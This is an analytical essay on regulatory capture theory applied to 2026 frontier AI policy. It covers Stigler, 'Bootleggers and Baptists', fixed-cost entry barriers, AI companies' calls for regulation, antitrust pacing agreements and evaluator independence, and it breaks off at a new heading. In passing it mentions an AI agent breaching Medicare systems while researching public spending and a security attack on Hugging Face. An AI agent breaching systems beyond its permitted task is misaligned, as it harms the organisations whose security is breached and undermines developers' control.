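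Stigler's evidence was weaker than his famous sentence suggests. He predicted that states would allow heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them, where railroads ran mostly long hauls, and where the roads were good. These three factors explained about half the variation in weight limits for four-wheel trucks, but only a quarter for six-wheel trucks. He also tested whether larger and more urban occupations got licensing laws earlier, and admitted that the results were "not robust". A later assessment in ProMarket says he "overclaims". His theory also doesn't account for campaigners such as Greenpeace, who want regulation but don't work for the industry.

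### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1976 Bruce Yandle, another economist, joined a federal council that reviewed proposed regulations. He expected companies to welcome his attacks on expensive rules, but some were afraid that he would succeed. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains why with the example of laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaign for these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, also like them, because they make more money when their legal competitors are closed. The Baptists' campaign gives politicians a respectable reason to pass the laws.

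A law can be good even if bootleggers support it. If closing bars on Sundays prevented deaths, it would do so regardless of who profited. Likewise, a rule requiring safety audits could protect the public even if a large AI developer supports it. To show that the developer captured the rule, a critic would have to find something in it that helps the developer at the public's expense, such as a requirement that only that developer already meets.

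Campaigns against regulation also attract both bootleggers and Baptists. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018) finds the same pattern in deregulation and notes that the winning moral arguments change a lot from one administration to the next. In the AI debate, companies that would save money without new rules can point to medical progress or competition with China. Many people sincerely believe these arguments, as the Baptists believed theirs.

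These coalitions can also break up. Yandle attributes airline deregulation to rising energy prices, population shifts, new aircraft and published research, which reduced demand for the old rules. By 1983 some airline executives wanted the protection back. Yandle called his theory "perhaps novel but crude" in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999). It explains such cases well in hindsight, but it is loose enough to fit almost any law that somebody profits from.

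### Why influence alone is not capture

Dal Bó's *Regulatory Capture* (2006) reviewed the research that followed Stigler, which by then covered many forms of influence, including officials moving between agencies and companies, lobbyists supplying information, and coercive pressure. But Dal Bó found that "empirical evidence on the causes and consequences of regulatory capture is scarce". Several years later, Moss and Carpenter still considered this broadly correct in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*.

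Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), split the definition of capture into two parts, the harm to the public interest and the industry influence that causes it. This leaves four possibilities:

| | The outcome serves the public | The outcome harms the public |
|---|---|---|
| **Industry influence produced it** | Useful participation | Capture |
| **Something else produced it** | Ordinary good policy | Ordinary policy failure |

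A company's influence on a bill is a reason to read the bill carefully, but it doesn't prove the bill is bad. If a developer tells officials that a proposed safety test doesn't work, and they replace it with a better one, the company has influenced the rule and the public is better off. A rule can also harm the public without any capture, for example if legislators set a compute threshold too high because they misunderstood the technology.

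The first part of the definition is hard to apply because people disagree about what the public interest is. Wei and colleagues asked experts what AI regulation should achieve and got 14 different goals. Someone who cares mostly about innovation may see a rule that delays a model by six months as evidence of capture, while someone who cares mostly about preventing catastrophe may think the same rule is far too weak.

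The second part requires evidence about causes, which critics often skip. Carpenter and Moss (2014) complain in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* that observers see capture behind almost any regulatory failure. The book reexamines a standard example from 1927, when federal regulators refused to open more radio frequencies to broadcasters. Later writers blamed the existing stations, which would have faced new competition. But the book found no evidence of improper influence. Every major interest group, including listeners and manufacturers, had supported the decision, and the stations were not the only ones who benefited from it.

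Their formal definition, which Wallach quotes in a review of the book, covers regulation "in law or application" and requires capture to happen "consistently or repeatedly", so one favorable decision would not be enough to show it.

Capture also comes in degrees. Moss and Carpenter call it "weak" if the regulation still does more good than harm, and "strong" if the public would be better off without it. In simplified form:

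net value = benefits − costs − damage from capture

Suppose a safety law would bring $10 billion in benefits and cost $4 billion. If lobbyists weaken it and destroy $3 billion of the benefits, it still brings a net benefit of $3 billion, and repealing it would be a mistake. If they destroy $7 billion, the law does $1 billion of net harm, and Congress should fix it or repeal it. Moss and Carpenter suspect that this second case, which they call strong capture, is quite rare, though they say good evidence is hard to find. If they are right, knowing that companies will influence an AI law is usually a reason to write it better and only occasionally a reason not to have one.

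### How a fixed cost can shut out rivals

Entry-barrier capture works best when a rule costs every company about the same amount, whatever its size. Suppose every frontier developer has to pay for an audit that costs $20 million a year:

| Annual revenue | Audit cost as a share of revenue |
|---|---|
| $65 billion | 0.03% |
| $500 million | 4% |
| $50 million | 40% |

The cost might force the smallest company to close, but the largest would barely notice it and could even come out ahead. If the largest earns 40 cents of profit on each extra dollar of sales, it would recover its $20 million by winning only $50 million in sales from failing rivals. Keeping out a start-up that might one day have taken a tenth of the market could be worth far more.

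California and New York use a threshold of $500 million in revenue for their main duties. With that threshold, the $50 million company would pay nothing, so the large company couldn't use the audit to get rid of it. The exemption would probably not have surprised Stigler, who noticed that small firms tend to have more influence in politics than in the market. He noted that the smallest oil refiners received import quotas equal to 11.4 percent of their daily consumption, compared with 3.8 percent for the largest.

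The threshold leaves two problems. A company just above the line still pays 4 percent of its revenue, about 130 times the share that the $65 billion company pays. It also faces a sudden jump in costs as it grows. If it makes a 10 percent profit before paying for the audit, it earns $50 million just below the line and $30 million just above it. It would have to reach $700 million in revenue to earn $50 million again:

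10% × $700 million − $20 million = $50 million

A company in that position has a reason to stay small or sell itself to a larger rival. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by phasing in the duty.

Comparing the cost of audits with revenue can also exaggerate the burden, because a young AI company mostly spends its investors' money. A company that barely met the FRONTIER Act's spending test, $1 billion over 36 months, would pay $60 million for three years of these hypothetical audits, or 6 percent of its spending. That is a real cost, but the $1 billion is a much bigger obstacle to a newcomer. One economist whom Wei and colleagues interviewed thought the idea of a regulatory barrier "just simply doesn't apply when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs". That is a slight overstatement, because an audit's cost could still matter to a company that had already raised the money and was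 struggling to raise more.

Other industries provide some evidence that costly rules favor large firms. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman. Established drug companies can afford to prove a new drug safe and effective far more easily than small innovators can, and the Dodd-Frank financial reforms of 2010 led many smaller banks to leave the market. Peltzman accepts that such rules may still do more good than harm.

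The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a privacy law that took effect in May 2018, allows a more precise measurement. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked the outside technology companies that more than 27,000 websites used for services such as advertising. In the week after enforcement began, websites' use of these vendors for EU visitors fell by 15 percent. Websites were more likely to keep the biggest vendors, so concentration in the vendor market rose by 17 percent. The overall changes faded by the end of 2018, though the law's effect lasted longer among advertising vendors.

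This result only partly supports the prediction that a well-meant law can help large firms. Websites dropped smaller suppliers, which is different from small suppliers failing because they couldn't afford to comply, and the effect was mostly temporary. The result also doesn't show that the large vendors captured the law, because a rule can help a company that did not ask for it.

### Capture that weakens rules

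Stigler wrote about regulators that controlled who could enter an industry and what prices it could charge. Health, safety and environmental regulation has grown a great deal since then, and companies usually want less of it. Moss and Carpenter call capture that weakens regulation "corrosive", and think it is "probably now considerably more common" than the kind Stigler described.

The audit example suggests why a large AI developer might want both kinds. Suppose a new model would add 10 percent to the revenue of the $65 billion company, or $6.5 billion a year. If a regulator held the model back for six weeks, the company would lose:

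$6.5 billion × 6 ÷ 52 = $0.75 billion

That is more than 37 times the annual cost of the audit. The company could readily support mandatory audits and still fight hard against any power to delay a release. If it got its way on both, the law would impose fixed costs on mid-sized rivals while doing little to stop a dangerous model. Critics who look only for excessive regulation or only for weak regulation would miss half of the problem.

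Companies can also benefit from a regulator that does very little. In 1892 a railroad president was advised not to seek the repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the first national railroad regulator. The advice came from Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general. He wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision, while its supervision was "almost entirely nominal". He expected it to become more sympathetic to the railroads as it got older.

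People have cited the letter ever since as proof that the railroads captured the commission. Carpenter and Moss reply that it shows only what one interested lawyer predicted. But the letter does show a possible motive. A frontier developer might rather have an agency that collects safety plans and never rejects one than no agency at all, because such an agency would make stronger laws seem unnecessary.

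### What AI policy experts saw in 2024

In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews to find out which kind of capture people close to AI policy expected. They spoke with congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. They did not contact anyone then working for a company that developed general-purpose AI models.

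Most interviewees worried that industry would obtain weak regulation or none. They described companies trying to widen the EU AI Act's exemption for open-source models and to raise its compute thresholds so that fewer models would count as advanced. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two were skeptical that companies were building barriers to entry. One said that developers were not yet trying because they had not successfully commercialized their products. That reason no longer holds, as Anthropic's stock market listing shows.

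The entry-barrier theory got some support from a former congressional staffer, who thought large companies might want to turn their existing practices into law, which would cost them little and force competitors to adopt the same practices. Safety frameworks are an obvious candidate, because the leading developers wrote their own before any law required them.

The interviewees named several main channels of influence:

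- *Agenda-setting* (15 of 17 interviews) means shaping which problems and solutions policymakers discuss. Companies told officials that regulation would lose an arms race with China, for example.
- *Advocacy* (13) includes private meetings, dinners and formal lobbying. Industry hired 85 percent of the Washington lobbyists who worked on AI in 2023, according to a count that Wei and colleagues cite.
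- *Academic capture* (10) happens when funding or access to computing power steers research toward questions that suit companies. University researchers often can't afford to study large models without a company's help.
- *Information management* (9) means withholding useful facts or releasing flattering ones. Interviewees mentioned how little OpenAI had published about GPT-4 compared with its earlier models.

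Talk about safety can be a form of agenda-setting. Some interviewees worried that voluntary commitments, including Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, would become the starting point for legislation and persuade lawmakers that the companies already had the problem under control. Wei and colleagues add that self-regulation is often beneficial and that they aren't accusing the companies of insincerity. A published safety plan gives legislators something concrete to work from, but it becomes a problem if they never ask what the company left out.

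Despite these worries, most interviewees did not think that industry had already captured American AI policy. The United States then had no binding federal rules for frontier models, which was an outcome they feared, but Congress was still debating the subject. Wei and colleagues warn that it can be premature to allege capture while a debate is under way.

The study helps explain how influence works, but its counts do not measure how often influence succeeds. It drew on only 17 interviews, and the researchers found some of the interviewees through people they knew. They also showed each interviewee a list of possible channels before asking which mattered most, and the list may have prompted some answers. The study excluded current employees of AI developers, which probably made interviewees more candid about the industry but left out the people who could best explain what the companies wanted.

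### Counting capture in the news

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues listed 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying and political contributions to retaliation against whistleblowers, and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles.

The most common argument accompanying these activities was that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16 percent of the articles. Complaints about red tape appeared in 15 percent. Appeals to the national interest, such as warnings about losing the AI race, came third, followed by claims about competitiveness at 12 percent.

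These figures show what journalists reported, and people on both sides could easily misuse them. The 249 instances are not a count of captured decisions, because some may not have led to a policy that harms the public. The argument that a rule would stifle innovation, for example, may be right, and it counts as part of capture only if it leads to such a policy. Several of the 27 mechanisms also describe bad behavior that need not influence policy. Under Wei and colleagues' definition, a company's breach of copyright law counts as capture only if the company also gets a harmful policy as a result.

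The mechanisms were hard to identify consistently. Two people read each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles, agreed on at least one for another 44, and had none in common for the remaining 35. They then discussed their disagreements and left out any mechanisms they could not agree on. This made the final list more careful, but another pair of readers might well have produced a different one.

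The choice of articles mattered even more. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the first 25 articles, which came from a collection that researchers had shared in a private forum, but in only 3 percent of the other 75, which came from a systematic search of Reuters alone. The difference must come largely from how the researchers selected the articles and from what Reuters chooses to cover. Neither set includes private meetings that no journalist hears about.

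Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that their study does not measure how much capture occurs or what causes it, yet they urge policymakers to treat capture as an emergency. The counts alone can't support that conclusion, but the list is a good guide to what an investigator should look for.

### When there is no rule

Companies can influence whether a regulator is created. If a safety law would have served the public and the industry's influence stopped it, the absence of the law meets both parts of the definition of capture. Opponents of regulation often cite capture as a reason to pass no law, since companies cannot capture a regulator that does not exist, but the lack of a law can itself be a result of capture.

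Stopping a law is also easier than passing one. An ordinary bill has to get through a committee and a floor vote in each house of Congress, and then the president has to sign it. Suppose it has an 80 percent chance at each of these five stages, and that the stages are independent. Its overall chance is:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 33%

If an industry that opposes the bill cuts its chance of passing just one stage to 20 percent, the overall chance falls to about 8 percent. An industry that wants the bill gains much less from influencing one stage, because even guaranteeing success there would raise the overall chance only to 41 percent. These numbers are invented and real stages are not independent, but American lawmaking does give an advantage to those who want to block legislation. This is one reason to expect weakening capture more often than entry-barrier capture in frontier AI.

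The absence of a law doesn't prove capture. Congress fails to pass most bills, and legislators can oppose a safety law because they honestly believe it would slow medical research or help China. The White House's letter against Utah's transparency bill shows political pressure, but not that developers were behind it. Proving capture would require evidence that developers had persuaded the White House to intervene, and a good argument that the bill would have left the public better off.

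## Are AI companies' calls for regulation an attempt at capture?

In September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest frontier developers, asked for binding rules for their industry. President Trump suggested that no industry asks for regulation that would ruin it. His former AI czar, David Sacks, accused the companies of seeking regulation that would protect them. The same rules can hardly both ruin and protect the companies, so it matters which rules they have supported. Their record is mixed. Both have backed laws that spare small rivals, which we would not expect if they were using regulation to keep competitors out, but Anthropic also circulated a draft bill with weaker enforcement than the FRONTIER Act.

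### What the companies asked for

OpenAI made the first of these calls on September 9, when its chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), urged Congress in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* to pass mandatory national safety rules before it adjourned. He wants common tests, independent assessments, stronger cybersecurity and incident reports. The rules would apply to a "handful of well-resourced laboratories" and exempt start-ups.

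Lehane would also require developers to promptly warn any organization whose security their models breach without permission. That would help victims like Hugging Face. But he limits the duty to breaches "during development or evaluation", so it might not have covered the Medicare breach, which occurred while an agent was researching public spending.

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12. He argued that companies should slow the growth of their models' abilities until safety work catches up, and proposed three steps, which Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* summarizes:

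1. Outside evaluators work inside each developer, with much the same access as employees. Anthropic adopted this step on its own, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would too.
2. Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from governments where necessary.
3. Democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, which Amodei accepts would be much harder.

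He wrote that the best way to slow down is "regulation that targets all US frontier AI companies", because, unlike promises, it would bind those that refuse to cooperate.

InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) describes five rules that Amodei proposed for a federal law on November 30. Developers would assess the risks of models they train or use in-house, as well as those they release. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and developers would have to accept embedded evaluators. A developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successors. The government could also block a model's training or use if its abilities outgrew its safeguards. Anthropic plans to try a waiting period of only 14 days voluntarily, so the law Amodei wants would be much stricter than his company's current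 plan.

### The accusations

Sacks replied to the September essay within a week, accusing the companies of "pretending antitrust law has to be suspended" so that they could form a cartel, as quoted by Townhall. He also said that METR, the nonprofit Amodei had named as a suitable evaluator, is "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". In August he had made a similar complaint, that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", according to Fortune (2026), referring to the state offices that issue driving licenses.

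The conservative commentator Erick Erickson made the economic case in the Townhall article. He argued that Amodei prefers audits to liability because an audit costs every company about the same, while liability grows with the use of a product. Suppose an audit costs $20 million a year, and a developer can expect to pay damages equal to 0.5 percent of its revenue:

| Annual revenue | Audit | Expected damages |
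|---|---|---|
| $65 billion | $20 million | $325 million |
| $50 million | $20 million | $0.25 million |

If Congress replaced liability with audits, the large company would save $305 million a year and the small one would pay almost $20 million more. A large company that wanted protection from smaller rivals would therefore have a strong reason to support the change.

But the argument depends on audits replacing liability. Erickson says the September essay left out product liability. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a post by thezvi on a widely read AI blog, reports that Amodei wrote in November that regulation should not weaken existing liability and that complying with it should not protect a company from lawsuits. He may have added this because of critics like Erickson, but it still means his proposal no longer replaces liability with audits. The $500 million revenue threshold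 in the California and New York laws also exempts the small company in the table from their main duties.

Erickson says he asked Anthropic's own model, Claude, to connect the evidence. He says it answered that this looked like a campaign for capture, and that it wrote nearly all of the article. Claude's answer is not additional evidence, but regardless of who wrote it, the argument about fixed costs is sound economics.

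Carney (2026) calls big business "the father of the regulations" in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*. On this view, companies that write the rules don't need to capture anyone later. This is closer to capture than it sounds, because Stigler's original theory already said that industries usually get regulation designed for their benefit. But Carney is right that it matters who writes the rules. Anthropic wrote its own federal bill and gave it to a small number of congressional offices. Its federal affairs chief, Anthony Cimino, said that policymakers had wanted to see what the company's ideas would look like as a bill, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

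### Would a coordinated slowdown be a cartel?

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. A court could treat an agreement to slow AI development as a restriction on output or innovation, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. The law firm says existing exceptions for joint research give only partial protection, so companies may need the government's involvement or a new exemption from Congress. In June, before Amodei's essay, Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might block a coordinated pause that Anthropic had raised as a possibility.

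Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, describes Amodei's request as one for an antitrust waiver that would let rival laboratories discuss joint limits on their pace. He adds that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, endorsed versions of the idea within hours.

Erickson thinks his best evidence is Amodei's remark that, for antitrust reasons, it would be "helpful for the U.S. government to mediate or at least enable these discussions." The remark fits the cartel theory, but a company that sincerely wanted to coordinate on safety would need the same permission. Amodei also asked for it publicly, which someone starting an illegal conspiracy would be unlikely to do.

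The companies might well profit from such an agreement. In the earlier example of a race between two developers, an enforceable agreement to be careful would raise their combined profits by $10 billion and remove a 20 percent chance of disaster. The extra profit would come from avoiding the disaster rather than from making customers pay more, as in a price-fixing cartel, so a gain for the companies doesn't prove a loss for everyone else.

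But the same exemption could cover an agreement that does nothing for safety. If the leading developers all delay their next models by six months, each can keep selling its old model without fear that the others will overtake it. They save money, and the public waits longer for something useful. In the earlier example, a delay of that length cost the public $20 billion.

A blanket waiver would therefore be a mistake. A narrower exemption could let developers share incident reports, agree on safety tests and delay a specific dangerous step, with officials present and a published record of their decisions. It should not cover prices, customers or ordinary release dates, and it should expire unless Congress renews it. If the developers refused those conditions, Sacks's accusation would look much stronger.

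Limits on progress would also be hard to enforce. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* points out that Amodei's model for a speed limit is the SALT arms treaties, which capped missiles that satellites could count. From outside, a data center training the next AI model looks like one answering users' questions. Without inspectors inside every laboratory, a careful company would obey the limit while a rival secretly broke it.

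### How independent are the evaluators?

Critics of METR link it to Anthropic through one of its alleged funders. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* says METR gets some of its money from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker. Holden Karnofsky, one of Open Philanthropy's founders, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister. The family relationship is real, but the funding claim is doubtful because it conflicts with METR's own account of its funding.

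AI safety is a small field, and many people in it have worked together or taken grants from the same few donors. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack, worked at Open Philanthropy for years. These ties don't show that METR would hide Anthropic's failures, but they are a good reason not to let METR be the only evaluator.

The Hugging Face report can't settle the matter either. It was unflattering to OpenAI, Anthropic's rival, so it shows little about how METR would treat Anthropic. The report acknowledges a worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders, and that worry is better documented than any link through a donor. An evaluator that needs a developer's permission for access has a reason to soften its criticism, whoever funds it.

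Anthropic has also hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, according to The American Conservative. The contract averages $200 million a year, about 0.3 percent of Accenture's annual revenue of around $70 billion, but the people who do the work could depend on it heavily.

Anthropic's June framework sets a higher standard. According to The Decoder, it would require each large developer to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to it. Evaluators would also be rated and assigned so that companies could not choose a lenient one. The developer would still pay the evaluator a fee, so "no financial ties" can only mean no ties beyond that fee. Having a public body choose the evaluator and collect the fee would be safer.

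Developers have also given evaluators less than the term "employee-like access" suggests, partly to protect trade secrets, according to thezvi's post on the second essay. A legal requirement could define what evaluators must be able to see, which a promise has so far failed to do.

Erickson goes further and alleges that Anthropic's owners fund the movement that wants to regulate it. He cites two investors, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, whose money has supported AI safety groups, including groups that amplified the researcher Jacob Coxon when he resigned. Some of his details are wrong. He says Moskovitz led Anthropic's first large funding round, but Anthropic announced in 2021 that Tallinn led it and Moskovitz participated. He also presents the Sanders bill as following within days of Coxon's resignation on September 8, but Sanders had announced it on September 3.

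Both men did invest in Anthropic and donate to the campaigners, but they had been funding AI safety work for years before the company existed. They may have done both because they thought AI was dangerous, which is a simpler explanation than regulatory capture. They could still profit from rules that favor Anthropic, so lawmakers should ask any group that testifies who funds it, including groups that AI investors fund to oppose regulation.

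### What each motive predicts

A company seeking protection from competition would support rules that burden its rivals more than itself, and would resist liability and strict enforcement. One sincerely concerned about safety would support rules that bind the largest developers most, including itself. A company might also support whatever rules it expects lawmakers to pass anyway, to influence the details.

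Some positions are much better evidence than others. Suppose an observer thinks protection and sincere concern are equally likely. A sincere company would back a mild disclosure law nine times in ten, and a protection-seeker would do so six times in ten, since the law costs it little. If the company backs the law, the chance that it is sincere rises only from 50 percent to 60 percent:

0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6) = 60%

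Now suppose the rule would really hurt the company, so that a sincere company would back it six times in ten and a protection-seeker only once. Support would then raise the chance to about 86 percent:

0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.1) ≈ 86%

These percentages are invented, but the principle is useful. Support for a cheap rule says little about anyone's motives.

The table gives the positions of five developers. SB 1047 was a California safety bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. Companies can voluntarily sign the EU code of practice to show how they will comply with the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models.

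| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Sought changes, then said benefits probably outweighed costs | Opposed | Opposed | Opposed | Musk supported it |
| SB 53 | Supports | Supports | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| RAISE Act | Supports | Supports | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| SB 315 | Supports | Supports | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Federal preemption | Opposed the 2025 moratorium; wants mainly a federal floor | Wants it alongside a comprehensive federal law | Supported it in 2025 | Unclear | Unclear |
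| EU code of practice | Signed | Signed | Signed | Refused | Signed only the safety chapter |

Anthropic's support for the three state laws is evidence against the idea that it is using regulation to keep out new competitors, because the laws' main duties fall on big companies. According to an August post archived by The Code, which appears to be Amodei's answer to his critics, Anthropic objected to SB 1047's lower threshold and has advocated tougher federal tests for frontier models than for less advanced ones, which would help challengers catch up.

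Weakening capture is harder to rule out. The state laws largely require things that Anthropic already did, such as publishing a safety framework, but the company still wrote a "frontier compliance framework" for SB 53 separate from its own safety policy. According to thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, critics call the new document weaker, with no binding provisions on models that Anthropic uses in-house. A company can sincerely support a law and still have its lawyers promise as little as possible under it.

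Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked to the press in the autumn, is the best evidence that AI companies' calls for regulation are self-interested. It had stronger preemption of state laws, stronger transparency rules and weaker enforcement than the FRONTIER Act, according to thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. Charlie Bullock, a legal analyst quoted there, said the draft gave officials almost no power to write detailed rules and a much weaker emergency shutdown power. He also saw improvements, including better access to information for auditors.

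Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce can suspend a model first and defend the decision afterwards. Cimino said Anthropic wanted the Commerce Department to need a federal court's approval to block a dangerous model, with an independent evaluator's assessment supporting the request. This would protect Anthropic by delaying even a justified order, but it would also protect any developer from an official with a grudge. Anthropic has reason to worry about that, since the Trump administration put export controls on two of its models in June. Bullock thought that distrust of the executive branch could explain why Anthropic wanted the government to have weaker powers, even if the company took safety seriously.

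The preemption clause is harder to defend. In 2025 Amodei opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws as "far too blunt an instrument", according to Quartz's *Anthropic's CEO has a problem with the GOP's push*. Cimino said Anthropic would accept preemption only in exchange for a very strong federal standard, and would revise the clause to leave more to the states. But the draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act, so it did not meet that condition. By the end of November Amodei wanted a federal law that would be "primarily" a floor. He may have changed his mind, or the draft may have shown what the company was willing to settle for.

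In his November text, Amodei rejects a legal shield for developers but doesn't seek liability rules tougher than existing law. Developers would be liable when they fail to take reasonable care, and courts would divide responsibility according to fault. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, wants mandatory liability and criminal penalties, according to The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026). Amodei's position is less generous to victims than strict liability, but he isn't resisting liability.

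OpenAI's record fits the third possibility best. By March 2025, the leading AI companies had gone from "begging for regulation" to talking about growth and beating China, according to Axios' *Chris Lehane on OpenAI's policy strategy for new Trump era* (2025). OpenAI then opposed separate state rules, as the Trump administration did. After the Hugging Face attack, it endorsed four California bills, including some it had lobbied against, according to NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models*. Lehane attributes the change to the recent jump in what models can do. That jump was real, but Congress was also becoming more likely to act without OpenAI.

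OpenAI says it supports the RAISE Act, but its president, Greg Brockman, was the biggest donor to a political group that campaigned against the act's main sponsor, according to Fortune (2026). Brockman is free to spend his own money this way, but doing so gives lawmakers some reason to doubt the company's support for the act.

OpenAI (2026) said openly in its June policy agenda that a comprehensive federal law should preempt state laws on the same frontier risks. In a September essay, Lehane endorsed state action until Congress acts. The two positions are compatible, and whether the combination is good for the public depends on how strong the federal law is. The essay doesn't mention liability, but little can be inferred from that because Lehane was writing about safety rules.

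The test is much less useful for separating the motives of Google, Meta and xAI, because their positions on the three state laws are less clear. Google's support for preemption and Meta's refusal to sign the EU code are consistent with wanting lighter rules, but both companies could sincerely think the rules were bad. Musk's support for SB 1047 looks public-spirited, but xAI was then a new company trying to catch up and could have benefited if the law slowed the leaders.

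### The effect on open-weight developers

Open-weight developers publish their models' trained parameters for anyone to run. Safety rules can burden them more than closed developers, even when the wording is identical. A closed developer can monitor how people use its model and withdraw it if something goes wrong, but an open-weight developer can't recall the copies, so after release it may be unable to follow a rule that requires monitoring or a working shutdown method. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares this to brand-name drug companies designing an approval process so costly that no generic drug could reach the market.

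The danger that justifies the rule is also real. Once a model that can help someone make a biological weapon is published, no official can recall it. A law that treats open and closed models identically must either ignore the fact that open models can't be recalled or make some open releases impossible.

OpenAI says it wants to avoid turning safety law into "open-weights policy by another name". Amodei wrote in August that slowing only the best models would help open-weight developers. How a law affects open models depends largely on how it sets its threshold. Erickson puts the best open models about four months behind the best closed ones. If a rule covers only the most advanced models at any given time, open models can stay four months behind and remain exempt. A rule that covers every model above a fixed level of compute or ability will apply to open models soon after it applies to the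 best closed ones. The American laws and main bills use fixed compute thresholds, so they don't work the way Amodei describes.

Erickson names Meta as the competitor most at risk, but also says it made more than $60 billion in profit last year. A $20 million audit would take about 0.03 percent of that. Fixed costs can't drive out a company that rich, but a ban on publishing certain models or a long approval process could hurt it. Costs are a greater threat to small open-weight laboratories, although the FRONTIER Act would leave those with little revenue in its lowest tier.

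Amodei's policy toward China is the part of his program that most clearly helps Anthropic against competitors. He wants to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment, cut off remote access to data centers, and crack down on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. Chinese companies make some of the strongest open-weight models and sell or give them to people who might otherwise pay for Claude. He offers a serious security reason for these measures, and many people with no stake in Anthropic share it. But because the measures serve both his company's interest and his stated concern, his support for them is poor evidence for either motive.

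### The interests on the other side

Opponents of regulation have financial interests too. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and investors in AI companies can save money when there are fewer rules. Nvidia would lose sales if Congress adopted tighter export controls. Dismissing Amodei's argument because of his financial interest would mean dismissing theirs as well.

Their behavior can be tested in the same way. Someone who opposes government control of AI on principle should object whichever company it affects. In *The VCs Who Screamed That Biden Would Kill Powerful AI Models*, Masnick (2026) accuses Trump-supporting investors of failing this test. He writes that they had warned that the Biden administration wanted to shut down powerful models, but cheered when the Trump administration's export controls led Anthropic to cut off access to two of its models. Masnick is a sharp critic of these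 investors, and his article doesn't show that all of them reacted this way. For those who did, dislike of Anthropic or loyalty to Trump explains the reaction better than a belief in free markets.

Masnick also reports that Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tipped off the government about the security flaw that led to the controls. This counts against any theory in which Anthropic's owners act together to protect it.

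### Why motives don't settle the question

Most of the companies probably have mixed motives. Safety can be good for business, because a reputation for caution attracts staff and sometimes customers. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over, and that those companies then usually take more interest in the practice. Executives can believe in a safety rule and also enjoy the advantage it gives them, and they may not know which matters more to them.

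People within a company also want different things. When the campaigner Nathan Calvin criticized Anthropic over its draft bill, Amodei replied with a list of decisions that had cost the company, including its delay of the Mythos model and its refusal to sell to Chinese-owned companies. Calvin had his own list, which included a letter to Congress, later walked back by Anthropic, that blamed the company's hacking incidents on misconfiguration. Both lists can be accurate, because the same company employs researchers who want to delay a model and lobbyists who want a gentler bill.

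A company's motives don't determine whether the rule it proposes is good. If OpenAI wants developers to notify the victims of break-ins for the selfish reason that it expects to do this anyway, the victims still find out sooner. And even if Anthropic's preemption clause came entirely from a sincere wish to get some federal law passed, it would still have stopped states from dealing with dangers that the federal law left out.

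A company's motives can help legislators decide which parts of its proposal to check. Its interests differ most from the public's over who chooses and pays the evaluators, how quickly an official can stop a model, and which state laws stay in force. Legislators should write those provisions themselves, with advice from people who don't work for a developer or hold its shares. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, takes a similar view from the left. He thinks Trump is foolish to say that no regulation is needed, but he doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules.

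## What do whistleblowers change?

Most people who know how a developer handles its models work for that developer. A whistleblower is a current or former insider who discloses wrongdoing or danger to an authority or the public. The best-known whistleblower of 2026, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic in September with a warning about human extinction, and lawmakers from both parties cited him within a day. But he revealed no secret, and whistleblower laws would have given him almost no protection.

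### Three different acts

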